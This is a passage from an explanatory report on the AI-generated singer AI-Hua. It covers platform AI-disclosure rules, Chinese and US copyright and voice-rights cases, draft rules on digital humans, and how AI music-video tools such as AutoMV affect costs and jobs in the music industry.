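Outside China, the platforms' own rules matter most for a release like this one. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to disclose photorealistic AI content but exempts unrealistic scenes, such as a person riding a unicorn through a fantasy world. AI-Hua's pictures could fit either category, because she looks like an actress in an old film but moves through scenery that looks painted. That matters less because YouTube also requires disclosure when AI creates all or part of the "music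 that's the main focus of the video", as the song is in a music video.

YouTube exempts effects that improve an existing recording, so Warner wouldn't have to disclose AI used only to clean up a human rapper's track. A synthetic lead voice goes well beyond such cleanup. Once the uploader discloses it, YouTube puts a notice in the expanded description, or on the player if the pictures are photorealistic. YouTube can also add the notice when its systems detect AI, or when the file contains C2PA metadata, a widely used record of how a file was made. Disclosure doesn't reduce a video's reach or advertising income.

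These are the rules as of autumn 2026. YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* introduced the disclosure tool in 2024, focusing on content that viewers could mistake for reality and exempting animation. It is unclear whether the rule on music already applied when AI-Hua's video came out.

Apple Music introduced tags for four parts of a release later, in March 2026. Record companies and distributors fill in the tags themselves, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music launches AI transparency tags*. Under the definitions that 9to5Mac reproduced, each tag applies when AI generated "a material portion" of that part. In August Apple confirmed that the tags were compulsory and promised listeners a visible "Made With AI" notice later in the year, according to MacRumors' *Apple Music to Label AI-Generated Songs* (2026).

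AI-Hua's single came out two months before Apple's tags existed, and Apple announced them for new deliveries. If Warner delivered the release again today, it would clearly have to tag the video. It would also have to tag the recording if AI generated the voice, since the lead vocal is a material part of any rap. Whether the cover picture needs a tag depends on how Wu made it. The composition tag covers lyrics and music, and Warner would have to ask Wu and the arrangers what they used to be able to fill it in correctly.

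Spotify's recommendation policy may matter more to Warner than a labelling notice. According to 爱范儿's *苹果 Apple Music 不想放过任何一首 AI 音乐* (2026), Spotify leaves music by an "AI Persona" out of its editorial and algorithmic recommendations by default, and Deezer, a French service, does the same with fully generated tracks. AI-Hua could avoid Deezer's exclusion because she has human arrangers and a vocal producer. But Spotify's rule also covers the character, and a singer with AI in her name is an obvious candidate for it even if people wrote every note. Exclusion would be a serious handicap for a new act that depends on recommendations.

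The services have a practical reason to act. More than a third of the music delivered to Apple Music each month is fully AI-generated, but these tracks get less than 0.5% of plays.

### Does anyone own the copyright?

Chinese copyright law protects original intellectual achievements in literature, art and science, and the courts look for a human author. The leading case on AI pictures is *Li v. Liu*, which the Beijing Internet Court decided in November 2023. Li had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman, which he posted on RedNote. Liu used it to illustrate a poem online without asking. Li had written prompts for the woman's appearance and the composition, listed what he didn't want, set the software's parameters, and adjusted the prompts and parameters after seeing early results. The court decided that these choices expressed his own aesthetic judgement,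 recognised him as the author and awarded him 500 yuan.

Chinese courts have since protected some AI-generated pictures but not others. In a case publicised in 2025, a court in Changshu, in the eastern province of Jiangsu, protected a picture of a half-heart on water that its maker had generated with Midjourney and then reworked in Photoshop. But a court in nearby Zhangjiagang refused to protect pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs, because the designer's prompts were simple and she couldn't show how she had arrived at the results. The Beijing Internet Court also rejected a claim over a picture of a cat pendant. The claimant had no original record of making it and offered a later reconstruction.

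Evidence may therefore decide a dispute over AI-Hua in China. Wu says that he revised for months, built a storyboard out of poses and threw out what didn't satisfy him, which is the sort of work that persuaded the court in *Li v. Liu*. But he would need to show the court the dated prompts, reference pictures, rejected clips and editing project, and an interview about his taste wouldn't replace them.

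Some Chinese legal and music industry figures would like a clearer rule on copyright in AI-generated works. WIPO's *Bureau de l'OMPI en Chine*, an account of a meeting in April 2025, reports that Feng Gang, a senior judge at the Beijing Intellectual Property Court, supported copyright for these works, but on different terms from human ones. Zhou Yaping, who runs a Chinese society that collects royalties for music recordings and videos, thought that AI music already meets the criteria for copyright, but that authorship and ownership remain difficult to determine. Zhou also wanted royalties to go mainly to the owners of the works used in training, who include his society's members.

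American law requires a greater human contribution. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone don't give a user enough control over the result to be its author. It had already refused to register the AI-generated part of Jason Allen's picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, though he had entered at least 624 prompts. Li would probably have lost in the US. In March 2025 a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work must have a human author to be copyrighted.

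The Copyright Office does accept two kinds of human contribution that matter for AI-Hua. It protects the way a person selects and arranges generated material, as it did in 2023 for the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, though it left the individual Midjourney pictures unprotected. If someone feeds their own drawing into the software, the Office also protects whatever remains visible of that drawing in the result. So if Wu drew the poses in his storyboard by hand, he may own the pose and composition of the shots based on them. If he generated the stills from text, he probably owns neither in the United States.

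No court has ruled on AI-Hua. Applied to her release, the two approaches would probably lead to these results:

| Part | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Lyrics and music | Yes for human writing; probably also for AI drafts that a person closely directed | Yes for human writing and for substantial human changes to AI drafts |
| Recording | Yes, through a separate right for its producer | Yes for the human share, such as creative editing and mixing |
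| Single shot | Probably, with good records | Only the visible parts of Wu's own drawings or later changes |
| Edited video | Yes | Yes for the selection and order of the shots |
| AI-Hua's look | Probably, with good records | Doubtful unless it began with Wu's own drawing |

The recording is the easiest part to protect in China because whoever first makes a sound recording has a right in it, even if it isn't original. It is debatable whether that right should cover a recording made entirely by software, but the claim is stronger for a track with arrangers, a vocal producer and a mixer. American law, by contrast, treats a sound recording as an ordinary work that needs an author.

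Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, the protection of a work depends on the law of the country where somebody copies it. A pirate who uploads the whole video would be liable in both China and the United States. Someone who prints one frame of AI-Hua on T-shirts would run a real risk in China but perhaps very little in the United States. That is a problem for a project meant to make money from a character. Warner or Wu could reduce it by registering her name and a standard picture of her as trademarks, which don't need an author but protect only against certain commercial uses.

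### Can a character be a performer?

The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled on the rights in a virtual human in 2023, in a case about Ada, a figure made by the Chinese company Mofa. Another firm had reused videos of her on Douyin. The court held that Ada's figure was a work of art and that copyright also covered the videos, but that Ada herself couldn't hold any rights. The performer was the woman whose movements and voice had driven the figure, and because she worked for Mofa, the company could exercise her economic rights.

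The same reasoning applies to KONG, who has a performer behind him. AI-Hua apparently has none, so nobody would hold a performer's right in her movements. A vocal producer who shapes a synthetic voice isn't performing in the ordinary sense either. But if someone rapped the song before software changed the timbre, that person has a performer's right, and Warner would need a contract with them even if the credits don't name them.

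### Borrowing from the Shaw Brothers

Copyright protects a particular expression, not ideas, methods or styles, so anyone may film a stern woman in white under a painted sky, add haze and grain, and freeze the action on a strike. The Changshu court applied this principle when it protected the picture of the half-heart but held that building a real half-heart from the same idea did not infringe the copyright.

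AI-Hua's video could run into copyright problems if it reproduced a recognisable sequence from a Shaw film, with the same staging and camera positions, or if a shot contained pieces of actual footage. The risk also depends on the country, because copyright terms differ. *Come Drink with Me* came out in 1966, and mainland China protects a film for 50 years after publication, so its protection there should have ended at the close of 2016. In the United States it would last for 95 years, until the end of 2061. The script and the music can have separate, longer terms.

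Copyright can also protect characters. Louis Cha, who wrote wuxia novels under the name Jin Yong, sued the author of a campus novel that had borrowed dozens of his characters. In 2023 the Guangzhou Intellectual Property Court found that their names, personalities and relationships together were detailed enough for copyright, and it upheld damages of 1.68 million yuan. AI-Hua has a surname, a suit and an attitude, but no published relationships or backstory. Until Wu writes the world he has planned, he would have little to sue over beyond her exact appearance.

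AI-Hua's poses, which were inspired by fighters, also raise the question of image rights. Nobody owns a fighting move, but the Chinese Civil Code gives people control over any image by which others can recognise them, and close relatives can defend the image of someone who has died. In 2019 a company run by Bruce Lee's daughter sued the Chinese fast-food chain Real Kungfu for 210 million yuan over its logo, which shows a man in a familiar fighting stance. Wu is fairly safe if he took only the position of the arms and legs, but would be less so if a reference picture had given AI-Hua an actress's face.

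Using software does not excuse infringement, and the company that runs the software can also be liable. In 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI service responsible for producing pictures of Ultraman, the Japanese superhero, and awarded the rights holder 10,000 yuan.

### What did Kling learn from?

A model that produces a convincing Hong Kong martial-arts film was very probably trained on some. The Kling Team has described how it filtered and captioned its training videos, but Kuaishou doesn't appear to have published a list of the films it used or of the owners who gave permission. Kuaishou also runs one of China's largest video apps, so it may also have used its users' uploads, though this is a guess.

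China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to use training data from lawful sources and to respect intellectual property, but they don't settle whether a provider needs a licence for every film. At a Tencent Music conference in August 2026, a panel of industry figures and a law professor asked for rules that cover training, built on "authorization, transparency and compensation", according to Tencent Music's *2026 TME Chinese Music Impact Summit Held* (2026).

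The American studios Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax, the Chinese maker of the Hailuo video generator, in September 2025 over its use of their characters. Warner Music has been a separate company from Warner Bros. since 2004. A similar case against Kuaishou wouldn't by itself make AI-Hua's video unlawful, since a rights holder would still have to show that the video copied something protected. But it would be awkward for Warner Music, because the company demands licences from firms that train AI on music.

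### Whose voice is it?

The Civil Code, in force since 2021, protects a person's voice in much the same way as a portrait. The Beijing Internet Court applied this to AI in April 2024. A voice actor, Yin, had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which passed the recordings to a software firm. The firm used them to make a text-to-speech voice, which was later sold in an app. The court rejected the companies' defence that they held rights in the recordings, because copyright in a recording doesn't include permission to turn the speaker's voice into an AI product. It ordered the media company and the software firm to pay 250,000 yuan.

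Warner owns a great many recordings, so this ruling matters to it well beyond AI-Hua. In China the company can't build a virtual singer from an artist's old albums just because it owns them; it also needs a separate agreement on the voice. Tencent Music made such an agreement with the studio of the pop star Wang Leehom for an AI version of him, which released the song "Letting Go". Wang reports that the rights in the work stayed entirely with the singer.

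The protection depends on whether people can recognise whose voice it is. In Yin's case, the court asked whether the general public, or people in the relevant field, could connect the timbre, intonation and manner of speaking with her. A generated voice that nobody can link to a real person doesn't harm anyone's identity. Gou similarly says in Wen Wei Po that cloning a singer's voice for commercial use without permission violates a personal right, but that the law can protect a new voice if the public can't link it to a particular artist and the training material was lawfully obtained.

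This test is stricter than it sounds because it refers to "people in the relevant field". Few rap fans could identify the singer behind a voice bank, but a studio engineer who works with her might recognise her immediately. Warner therefore needs to know where AI-Hua's voice came from. If it came from a commercial voice bank, the original singer has presumably agreed to its use in songs, but Warner should check that the licence covers a permanent character as well as a single track. If it is a mixture of licensed voices, like the one Cheerful Music used for Lynn, the contracts are the main protection. If it came from a song generator, perhaps nobody outside the company that trained the generator knows whose voices were used.

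A famous singer's rights can be hard to enforce even when they are clear. Si Xinying, a marketing expert, told Wang that nearly every step of such a case is technically difficult and that the cost far exceeds the likely return. The Hong Kong singer and actor Jordan Chan took another approach in 2025, after somebody used an AI version of his voice for "街角的晚风" ("Evening Breeze on the Corner"), a song that spread on Douyin. He bought the song from its author and sang it himself at concerts in Ningbo and Xi'an.

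The Civil Code gives voice rights only to human beings, so AI-Hua has none, and her owner has a weaker claim to her voice than any amateur singer has to their own. Copyright doesn't help much either. Wang notes that timbre is harder to protect than melody or lyrics, and that an imitator can change a few settings to avoid an exact copy. A competitor could probably launch an AI singer who sounds just like AI-Hua, provided that the songs were new and the marketing didn't confuse the public.

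### Rules for digital humans

The Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for "digital humans" in April 2026 and took comments until 6 May (Tang, 2026, *Digital Human Information Services Regulated*). The rules would require security assessments and the filing of algorithms with the regulator (Digital Watch, *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services*). In August, Chen Bing was still urging the government to put them into effect (2026, *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用*).

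The draft defines a digital human as a virtual figure that imitates human appearance and has a voice, behaviour, the ability to interact or a personality. Either a person or a computer can control it. AI-Hua seems to fit even if she doesn't interact with anyone, because the figure needs only one of those four traits. *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议* (Huang Chunlin, 2026), a lawyer's guide for retailers, explicitly includes figures made only for one-way display.

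Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, praises the draft for dividing responsibility between technical suppliers, service providers, users and platforms. For AI-Hua, Kuaishou would probably be the technical supplier and RedNote a platform. Wu's and Warner's roles are less clear because nobody has said publicly which of them runs her. The draft makes whoever actually controls a digital human ultimately responsible for it, so their contract would have to settle who controls AI-Hua. The draft would also forbid basing a digital human on a particular person's face or voice without consent.

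Another set of rules, in force since 15 July 2026, covers only AI services that offer continuing emotional interaction, such as companionship. 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) lists duties to remind people that they are talking to a machine and to warn those who become too dependent. These rules don't cover a finished music video, because it isn't interactive, but Warner would need to consider them if it gave AI-Hua a chat service for her fans.

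Beijing has a pilot permit scheme for live shows by digital humans, which issued its first permit, a "digital artist card", to Yuri on 11 June 2026. According to the Beijing Municipal Government, the review covers who owns the digital human, whether its AI model produces safe content, and how secure the operation is on site and online. The authorities also monitor performances in real time so that people can step in quickly.

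The card is a permit for a trial and gives Yuri no legal personality or rights of her own. A single district issued it, so its force is unclear elsewhere, including in Shanghai, where her large concert took place in September. If Warner applied for a card for AI-Hua, it could easily show that the content of a fixed recording is safe. Proving ownership might take longer, since Warner and Wu would have to show the panel their agreement.

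### Getting paid for an AI song

Tencent Music and NetEase run separate reward schemes for AI songs, and Wang's account suggests that AI-Hua fits neither very well. Tencent's paid AI channel, Qimingxing ("Morning Star"), releases songs only on Tencent's own services. That may suit an amateur, but Warner wanted the single on streaming services worldwide, and Tencent's competitor NetEase carried it from the first day.

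NetEase offers musicians and some other users its AI songwriting tool, Tianyin, and pays a bonus for AI songs. Wang doesn't give the rates or explain how much AI a song must contain to qualify. A record company with its own distribution contract may have no use for the bonus if its ordinary royalties are higher.

The human credits would help Warner earn ordinary royalties on AI-Hua's songs at Tencent and claim copyright in the United States, but a bonus for AI songs would reward it for emphasizing the software's contribution. Warner can't safely give different services different accounts of the same recording, so it needs one accurate record of who or what made each part.

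## What happens to the people who make music and videos?

AutoMV, a system that researchers at Queen Mary University of London helped to build, takes a finished song and produces a video of the same length without a human director. *AutoMV* (Tang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost at $10 to $20 a song and the production time at about 30 minutes, compared with at least $10,000 and weeks of work for a professional team. Queen Mary's Centre for Digital Music described a larger drop, from tens of thousands of pounds to roughly the cost of an API call (a single request to an online AI service), although AutoMV makes many such requests for each video.

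### From a song to a video without a director

AutoMV links existing AI models together and needs no training. It first analyses the song. One program describes the genre, mood and instruments, another finds the verses and choruses, and others separate the voice from the accompaniment and transcribe the lyrics with timings. If the lyrics are online, the system uses them to correct its transcript.

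A language model serving as screenwriter then divides the song into segments, normally 3 to 15 seconds long, and plans what happens in each. It interprets each line in the context of the whole song, because a literal picture of a metaphor often misses the meaning. It also writes a "character bank" containing a fixed description of each character. A second language model, serving as director, turns the scenes into instructions for single shots and inserts the same description whenever a character returns. Kling's subject library does the same job with pictures.

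Next, an image generator makes a still for each shot, and a video generator animates it in clips of 3 to 8 seconds. For lines where lip movement matters, such as the start of a chorus, a different model matches the lips to the isolated voice. Another AI model checks up to three versions of every still and clip, rejects impossible movements and keeps the version that fits best.

Tang and colleagues tested the system on 30 released songs that had official videos, 13 in Chinese, 13 in English and four in other or mixed languages. They also ran two commercial services, OpenArt and Revid, on the same songs. Three music industry professionals scored the videos from 1 to 5 on 12 criteria. They weren't told who or what had made each video, but they may well have recognised some of the official ones.

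| Maker | Cost per song | Time | Average expert score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revid | $10 | 5–10 minutes | 1.06 |
| OpenArt | $20–40 | 10–20 minutes | 1.58 |
| AutoMV | $10–20 | 30 minutes | 2.19 |
| Professional team | At least $10,000 | Weeks | 3.64 |

Each video had only one rater, so a strict or generous expert could shift its score undetected. In a separate batch of ratings, the full AutoMV system scored 2.42 instead of 2.19, which hints at how much scores can vary. That difference of 0.23 is much smaller than AutoMV's 0.61 lead over OpenArt or the 1.45 gap between AutoMV and the official videos. The ranking is therefore probably right, even if the exact scores are not.

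If anything, the scoring was unkind to the professionals. One criterion, worth a tenth of the total, rewards the purposeful use of an AI look, and the official videos averaged 1.07 on it. Without that criterion they would score about 3.9 and AutoMV about 2.3. AutoMV did worst on creativity, with 1.03, where a score of 1 means that a video completely follows existing templates. (The official videos managed only 2.48.)

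The cost figures are rougher than the scores. The $10,000 comes from books and papers about the industry, published in 2013 and 2023, not from the budgets of the 30 official videos. AutoMV's figure is also an estimate, and it is unclear whether it includes the cost of the eight high-end Nvidia chips that run part of the system. If it doesn't, renting them for half an hour would add $8, assuming $2 an hour for each chip.

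None of this closes a price gap of 500 to 1,000 times. But a singer who can afford a $10,000 video may not want the cheap one, which scored 2.19. A singer with $15 couldn't have hired a film crew anyway, so the crew loses no work when that singer uses AutoMV.

### What did AI-Hua's video cost?

Her budget isn't public. Neither China Daily nor Music Business Worldwide gives a figure for the video or the song.

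AutoMV's costs are a poor guide to the cost of AI-Hua's video because AutoMV works without a director, and Wu Zhiqi spent months directing. His time was probably the largest expense. If he worked on nothing else from the September demo to the January release, and a month of his time is worth 20,000 yuan, those four months would cost 80,000 yuan, or almost $12,000, before any software fees or payments to the music team. The wage is invented, and he may have had other work, but on these assumptions AI-Hua's video cost more than the minimum for a conventional one.

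Other videos with human directors make better comparisons. Stash's *Sijin Liu Dreams Up “Ici (Remix)” Music Video for Bai yun* describes one that took three weeks on a limited budget. The software drew insects badly when several shared a frame, because there were so many legs and antennae. The makers generated the pictures at very high resolution and added motion blur by hand to hide the remaining errors. *Clandestina*, the video for Emma Peters, also took three weeks. Metaphrenie, the studio that made it, says in its publicity that the video would have cost $3 million to make traditionally, but gives no breakdown.

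Even if the $3 million figure is accurate, camera operators and set builders did not necessarily lose that much work, because hardly anyone would have spent that on a video for a cover version. The makers of the insect video say it would have been impossible without AI tools. AI-Hua began similarly, as a short test by one artist who had no obvious way to hire a stunt team and build painted mountains.

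Warner, by contrast, has money for videos. If it pays a director like Wu for its next martial-arts video instead of a conventional crew, the crew loses a job. Li Qiangjun of iFlytek Music told Wen Wei Po that the falling cost of videos will help virtual singers over the long term by letting their makers give them a fuller visual identity. That would move some spending towards performers who need no camera crew. Tang and colleagues accept, in a single sentence, that lower costs may change employment for music video professionals.

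### Half the staff in Beijing

Lu Xiaoxu, the Beijing producer with about a dozen virtual singers and groups, has already laid off about half of his roughly 50 employees and taken two of his three recording rooms out of service, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in December 2026. He brought AI into his studio in 2024 and later changed its business from producing music to creating and managing virtual acts. He reorganised the remaining staff into two main departments, one for AI visuals and one for AI music.

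Lu also stopped managing human singers because he found the work "difficult to control and extremely energy-consuming", so they lost a manager as well as a place to record. The change hasn't reduced Lu's own workload. He sleeps at the studio six nights a week and says he needs the time to learn and experiment with the tools.

The studio no longer does the same work, so its smaller staff doesn't show that 25 people with AI can do the work of 50. The report doesn't cover which employees left, how much the studio earned before and after, or whether demand for its old services was already falling. It does show that the owner of a music business can decide he no longer needs half his staff or any human singers. One report can't establish how common such decisions are, and a reporter writing about disruption is more likely to visit a studio that cut its staff than one that carried on as before.

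The same report describes a man whose move to AI apparently put nobody out of work. Jin Yu performed stand-up comedy for three years while running two coffee shops, then left the stage because he had become too shy to face hundreds of people. He now writes jokes for Bridget, an AI-generated comedian with a bob and an olive green jacket, and his most popular video has 13 million views. Douyin, the video platform, says creators like him can work as a "one-man band". Creators who work this way don't hire other people, but most of them couldn't have paid anyone anyway.

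On-screen performers are worried as well. *Rise of AI performers triggers concerns about human actors* (Li, 2026) describes Fang Taozi, the AI-generated star of a short drama called *The Girl Who Was Fired*. The series had 200 million views in under two months, and Fang has brand deals and more than 400,000 followers on Douyin. AI-Hua's video also has a leading role but no actress. The loss of work is easier to see in Fang's case, because short dramas are an established source of work for actors, while few record companies were looking to hire a performer like AI-Hua.

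### Surveys of use and income

To measure the effect on jobs, researchers would need to compare how much paid work singers, arrangers and editors had before these tools arrived with how much they have now. Several recent surveys cover related questions.

Estimates of how many musicians use AI vary widely. ArtistDirect's *AI Music Adoption Among Musicians* (2026) collects results ranging from 29%, in an earlier study by German and French rights societies, to 87% of 1,241 users of LANDR, a company that sells music software. A Spanish society found 34% among 1,257 creators, an Australian and New Zealand one 38% among 4,274 respondents, and a Finnish one 47%. People who already use music software online are naturally keener on AI, so the societies' figures are probably more accurate for musicians in general.

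"Use" is also too broad a term to show how AI affects jobs. One musician removes noise from a recording with AI, and another generates a drum part that she would once have paid a drummer to play. Both answer yes, but a drummer lost a day's pay only in the second case.

Income is a better measure, though it has many causes. *74% Of Musicians Earned Under $1K, 82% Can't Afford to Tour* (Houghton, 2026) reports a survey by the distributor Ditto Music in which 74% of independent musicians earned less than $1,000 in the previous year. Musicians were badly paid long before song generators existed, so the figure can't be blamed on AI. But it suggests that most of these musicians have no full-time music job to lose, so any harm from AI would be two or three fewer bookings a year, which ordinary employment statistics would miss.

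Chen reports that Tencent Music's platforms received 107,000 new songs a day in 2025, up from 76,000 the year before, and that AI-generated songs made up 36.2% of new releases by December. If that share applies to the uploads, about 39,000 songs a day were AI-generated and 68,000 were not. AI could then account for the whole increase, and the number of other songs may have fallen.

Over the same year, the gross revenue of China's music industry grew by 5.3%, to 519 billion yuan. The industry as a whole did not collapse, but the total doesn't show who received the money. Platforms and record companies could have earned more while session singers earned less.

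The many new AI songs have so far taken few listeners from human musicians, at least on Apple Music, where fully AI-generated tracks get less than 0.5% of plays. But counts of AI music depend partly on uploaders being honest. Kielty (2026) writes in *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds* that the 40% includes AI-assisted music, and that uploaders had presented about a third of those tracks as human-made.

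Some professional musicians object to the use of their recordings to train AI, whether or not it replaces them. The American Federation of Musicians launched a campaign in October 2026 over the use of its members' recordings. *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026), a sympathetic account on the artists' rights site The Trichordist, summarises the campaign's demands as consent, credit and compensation. The union was due to resume talks on 3 November with Warner, Universal, Sony and Disney's Hollywood Records about the agreement that covers musicians on recordings.

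Warner's deal with Suno shows why the union is concerned, because the choices Warner promised artists don't explicitly cover the use of recordings for training. A violinist who played on a hit for a day's fee may have no famous name or voice to protect, only the performance in the recording. The union's agreement wouldn't cover AI-Hua's arrangers in China, but it could affect the terms on which Warner licenses music to AI companies.

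### Artists, singers and "perfect mediocrity"

Wu Zhiqi told China Daily that AI forces creators to learn more rather than replacing them. He has an interest in this view, since it makes his own part in AI-Hua seem more impressive.

The AutoMV study still supports him. Tang and colleagues also had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash score the videos, and it gave AutoMV and the official videos the same average, 4.5 out of 5. It ranked the weaker automatic systems correctly, but its scores didn't show the large gap that the human experts found between AutoMV and the official videos. A director who let a model like this choose the shots would accept a lot of mediocre ones. Jin Yu's experience is similar. He first asked AI to write jokes and found them poor, and he can hear when a wrongly stressed word or a badly timed pause spoils one of his own.

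But Wu is talking about the person in charge. A director who learns to edit becomes more skilled, but may also stop paying an editor. Lu's studio largely fits this description. Its owner is constantly learning, and about 25 former employees no longer work there. So Wu's point may hold for directors, but it offers little reassurance to their crews.

Wang Xuan, the composer at the Communication University of China, told Wen Wei Po that AI won't replace artists but will "mercilessly" replace some singers. Software needs no studio booking, performs consistently and can produce many versions of a vocal quickly, so she expects it to dominate background music for short videos and games before long. She values the technology's ability to make voices that no human could produce, but complains that the typical AI singer offers "perfect mediocrity", an average of everyone's taste with the flaws removed.

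The evidence for Wang Xuan's claim that AI produces mediocre work is mixed. AutoMV's creativity score of 1.03 fits her description, but it concerns pictures, and a fully automatic system is the easiest kind to criticize. The Shanghai gala seems to count against her claim about singing, because the AI voices that fooled the audience had, according to the broadcaster, the kind of human detail she says AI removes. A good vocal producer can put such details back, as AI-Hua's may have done. Her criticism may apply best to software output that nobody has corrected.

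Her forecast about singers is easier to believe, because Lu has already given up managing human ones. The scale of the replacement is harder to judge. Wen Wei Po's article presents the growth in output as large-scale replacement and cites the 7 million songs that Suno's users generate on a peak day. Almost none of those songs would have given a singer work, because people don't hire singers for casual songs such as a joke about a colleague's birthday. It would be more useful to know how many games and advertisements used a paid singer last year and a generated one this year.

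Her distinction may also be impossible to disprove. If everyone who loses work counts as a mere "singer", then AI has never replaced an artist. To test the claim, somebody would have to name the artists first and check on them a few years later.

Doudou, whose team makes VioletZero, answers the charge that AI singing has no feeling by saying that a voice is only sound waves. She says people write the emotion into the melody and words, and AI merely conveys it. This is a fair defence of songwriters, and it explains how some of VioletZero's listeners can find their own feelings in her songs. But it also supports Wang Xuan's main point about jobs. If the voice only conveys feeling that is already in the song, a producer has little reason to pay a human to sing.

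Doudou probably goes too far, since two singers can perform the same words and notes and only one of them may move the listener. VioletZero has also released over a hundred covers, so the feeling in much of her catalogue comes from songwriters outside the team, and listeners may be remembering the original singers too. It is just as uncertain whether her critics are reacting to the sound or to their own expectations, and only a blind test could separate the two. Wen Wei Po notes that many people approach a song with fixed expectations once they know that AI made it, and a music fan in the article finds AI singing "too tidy".

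Li Qiangjun says that AI singers are a new medium and a creative tool, not a replacement for human singers. That may be his company's intention, but Lu used the same kind of tool and decided differently. The effect on jobs therefore depends at least as much on the owners who buy the technology as on the firms that promote it.

Some of these acts create work for musicians. China Daily reported that Yuri shared her Shanghai concert with human musicians, and each of Dream Maker's avatars has a human performer. AI-Hua's single gave work to a small music team, but the summary of her record doesn't credit a singer. Wang Xuan expects the singer's job to disappear.

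Wang Xuan advises musicians to stop competing with software on flawless singing and to develop what it can't copy, such as their own experience and cultural knowledge. She says they should use AI to try out styles or improve an arrangement, but make the creative decisions themselves. Established singers can do that, but beginners will find it harder, because singers have often earned a living and learned the trade by recording demos, advertisements and game music, and she expects AI to take over much of that work first.
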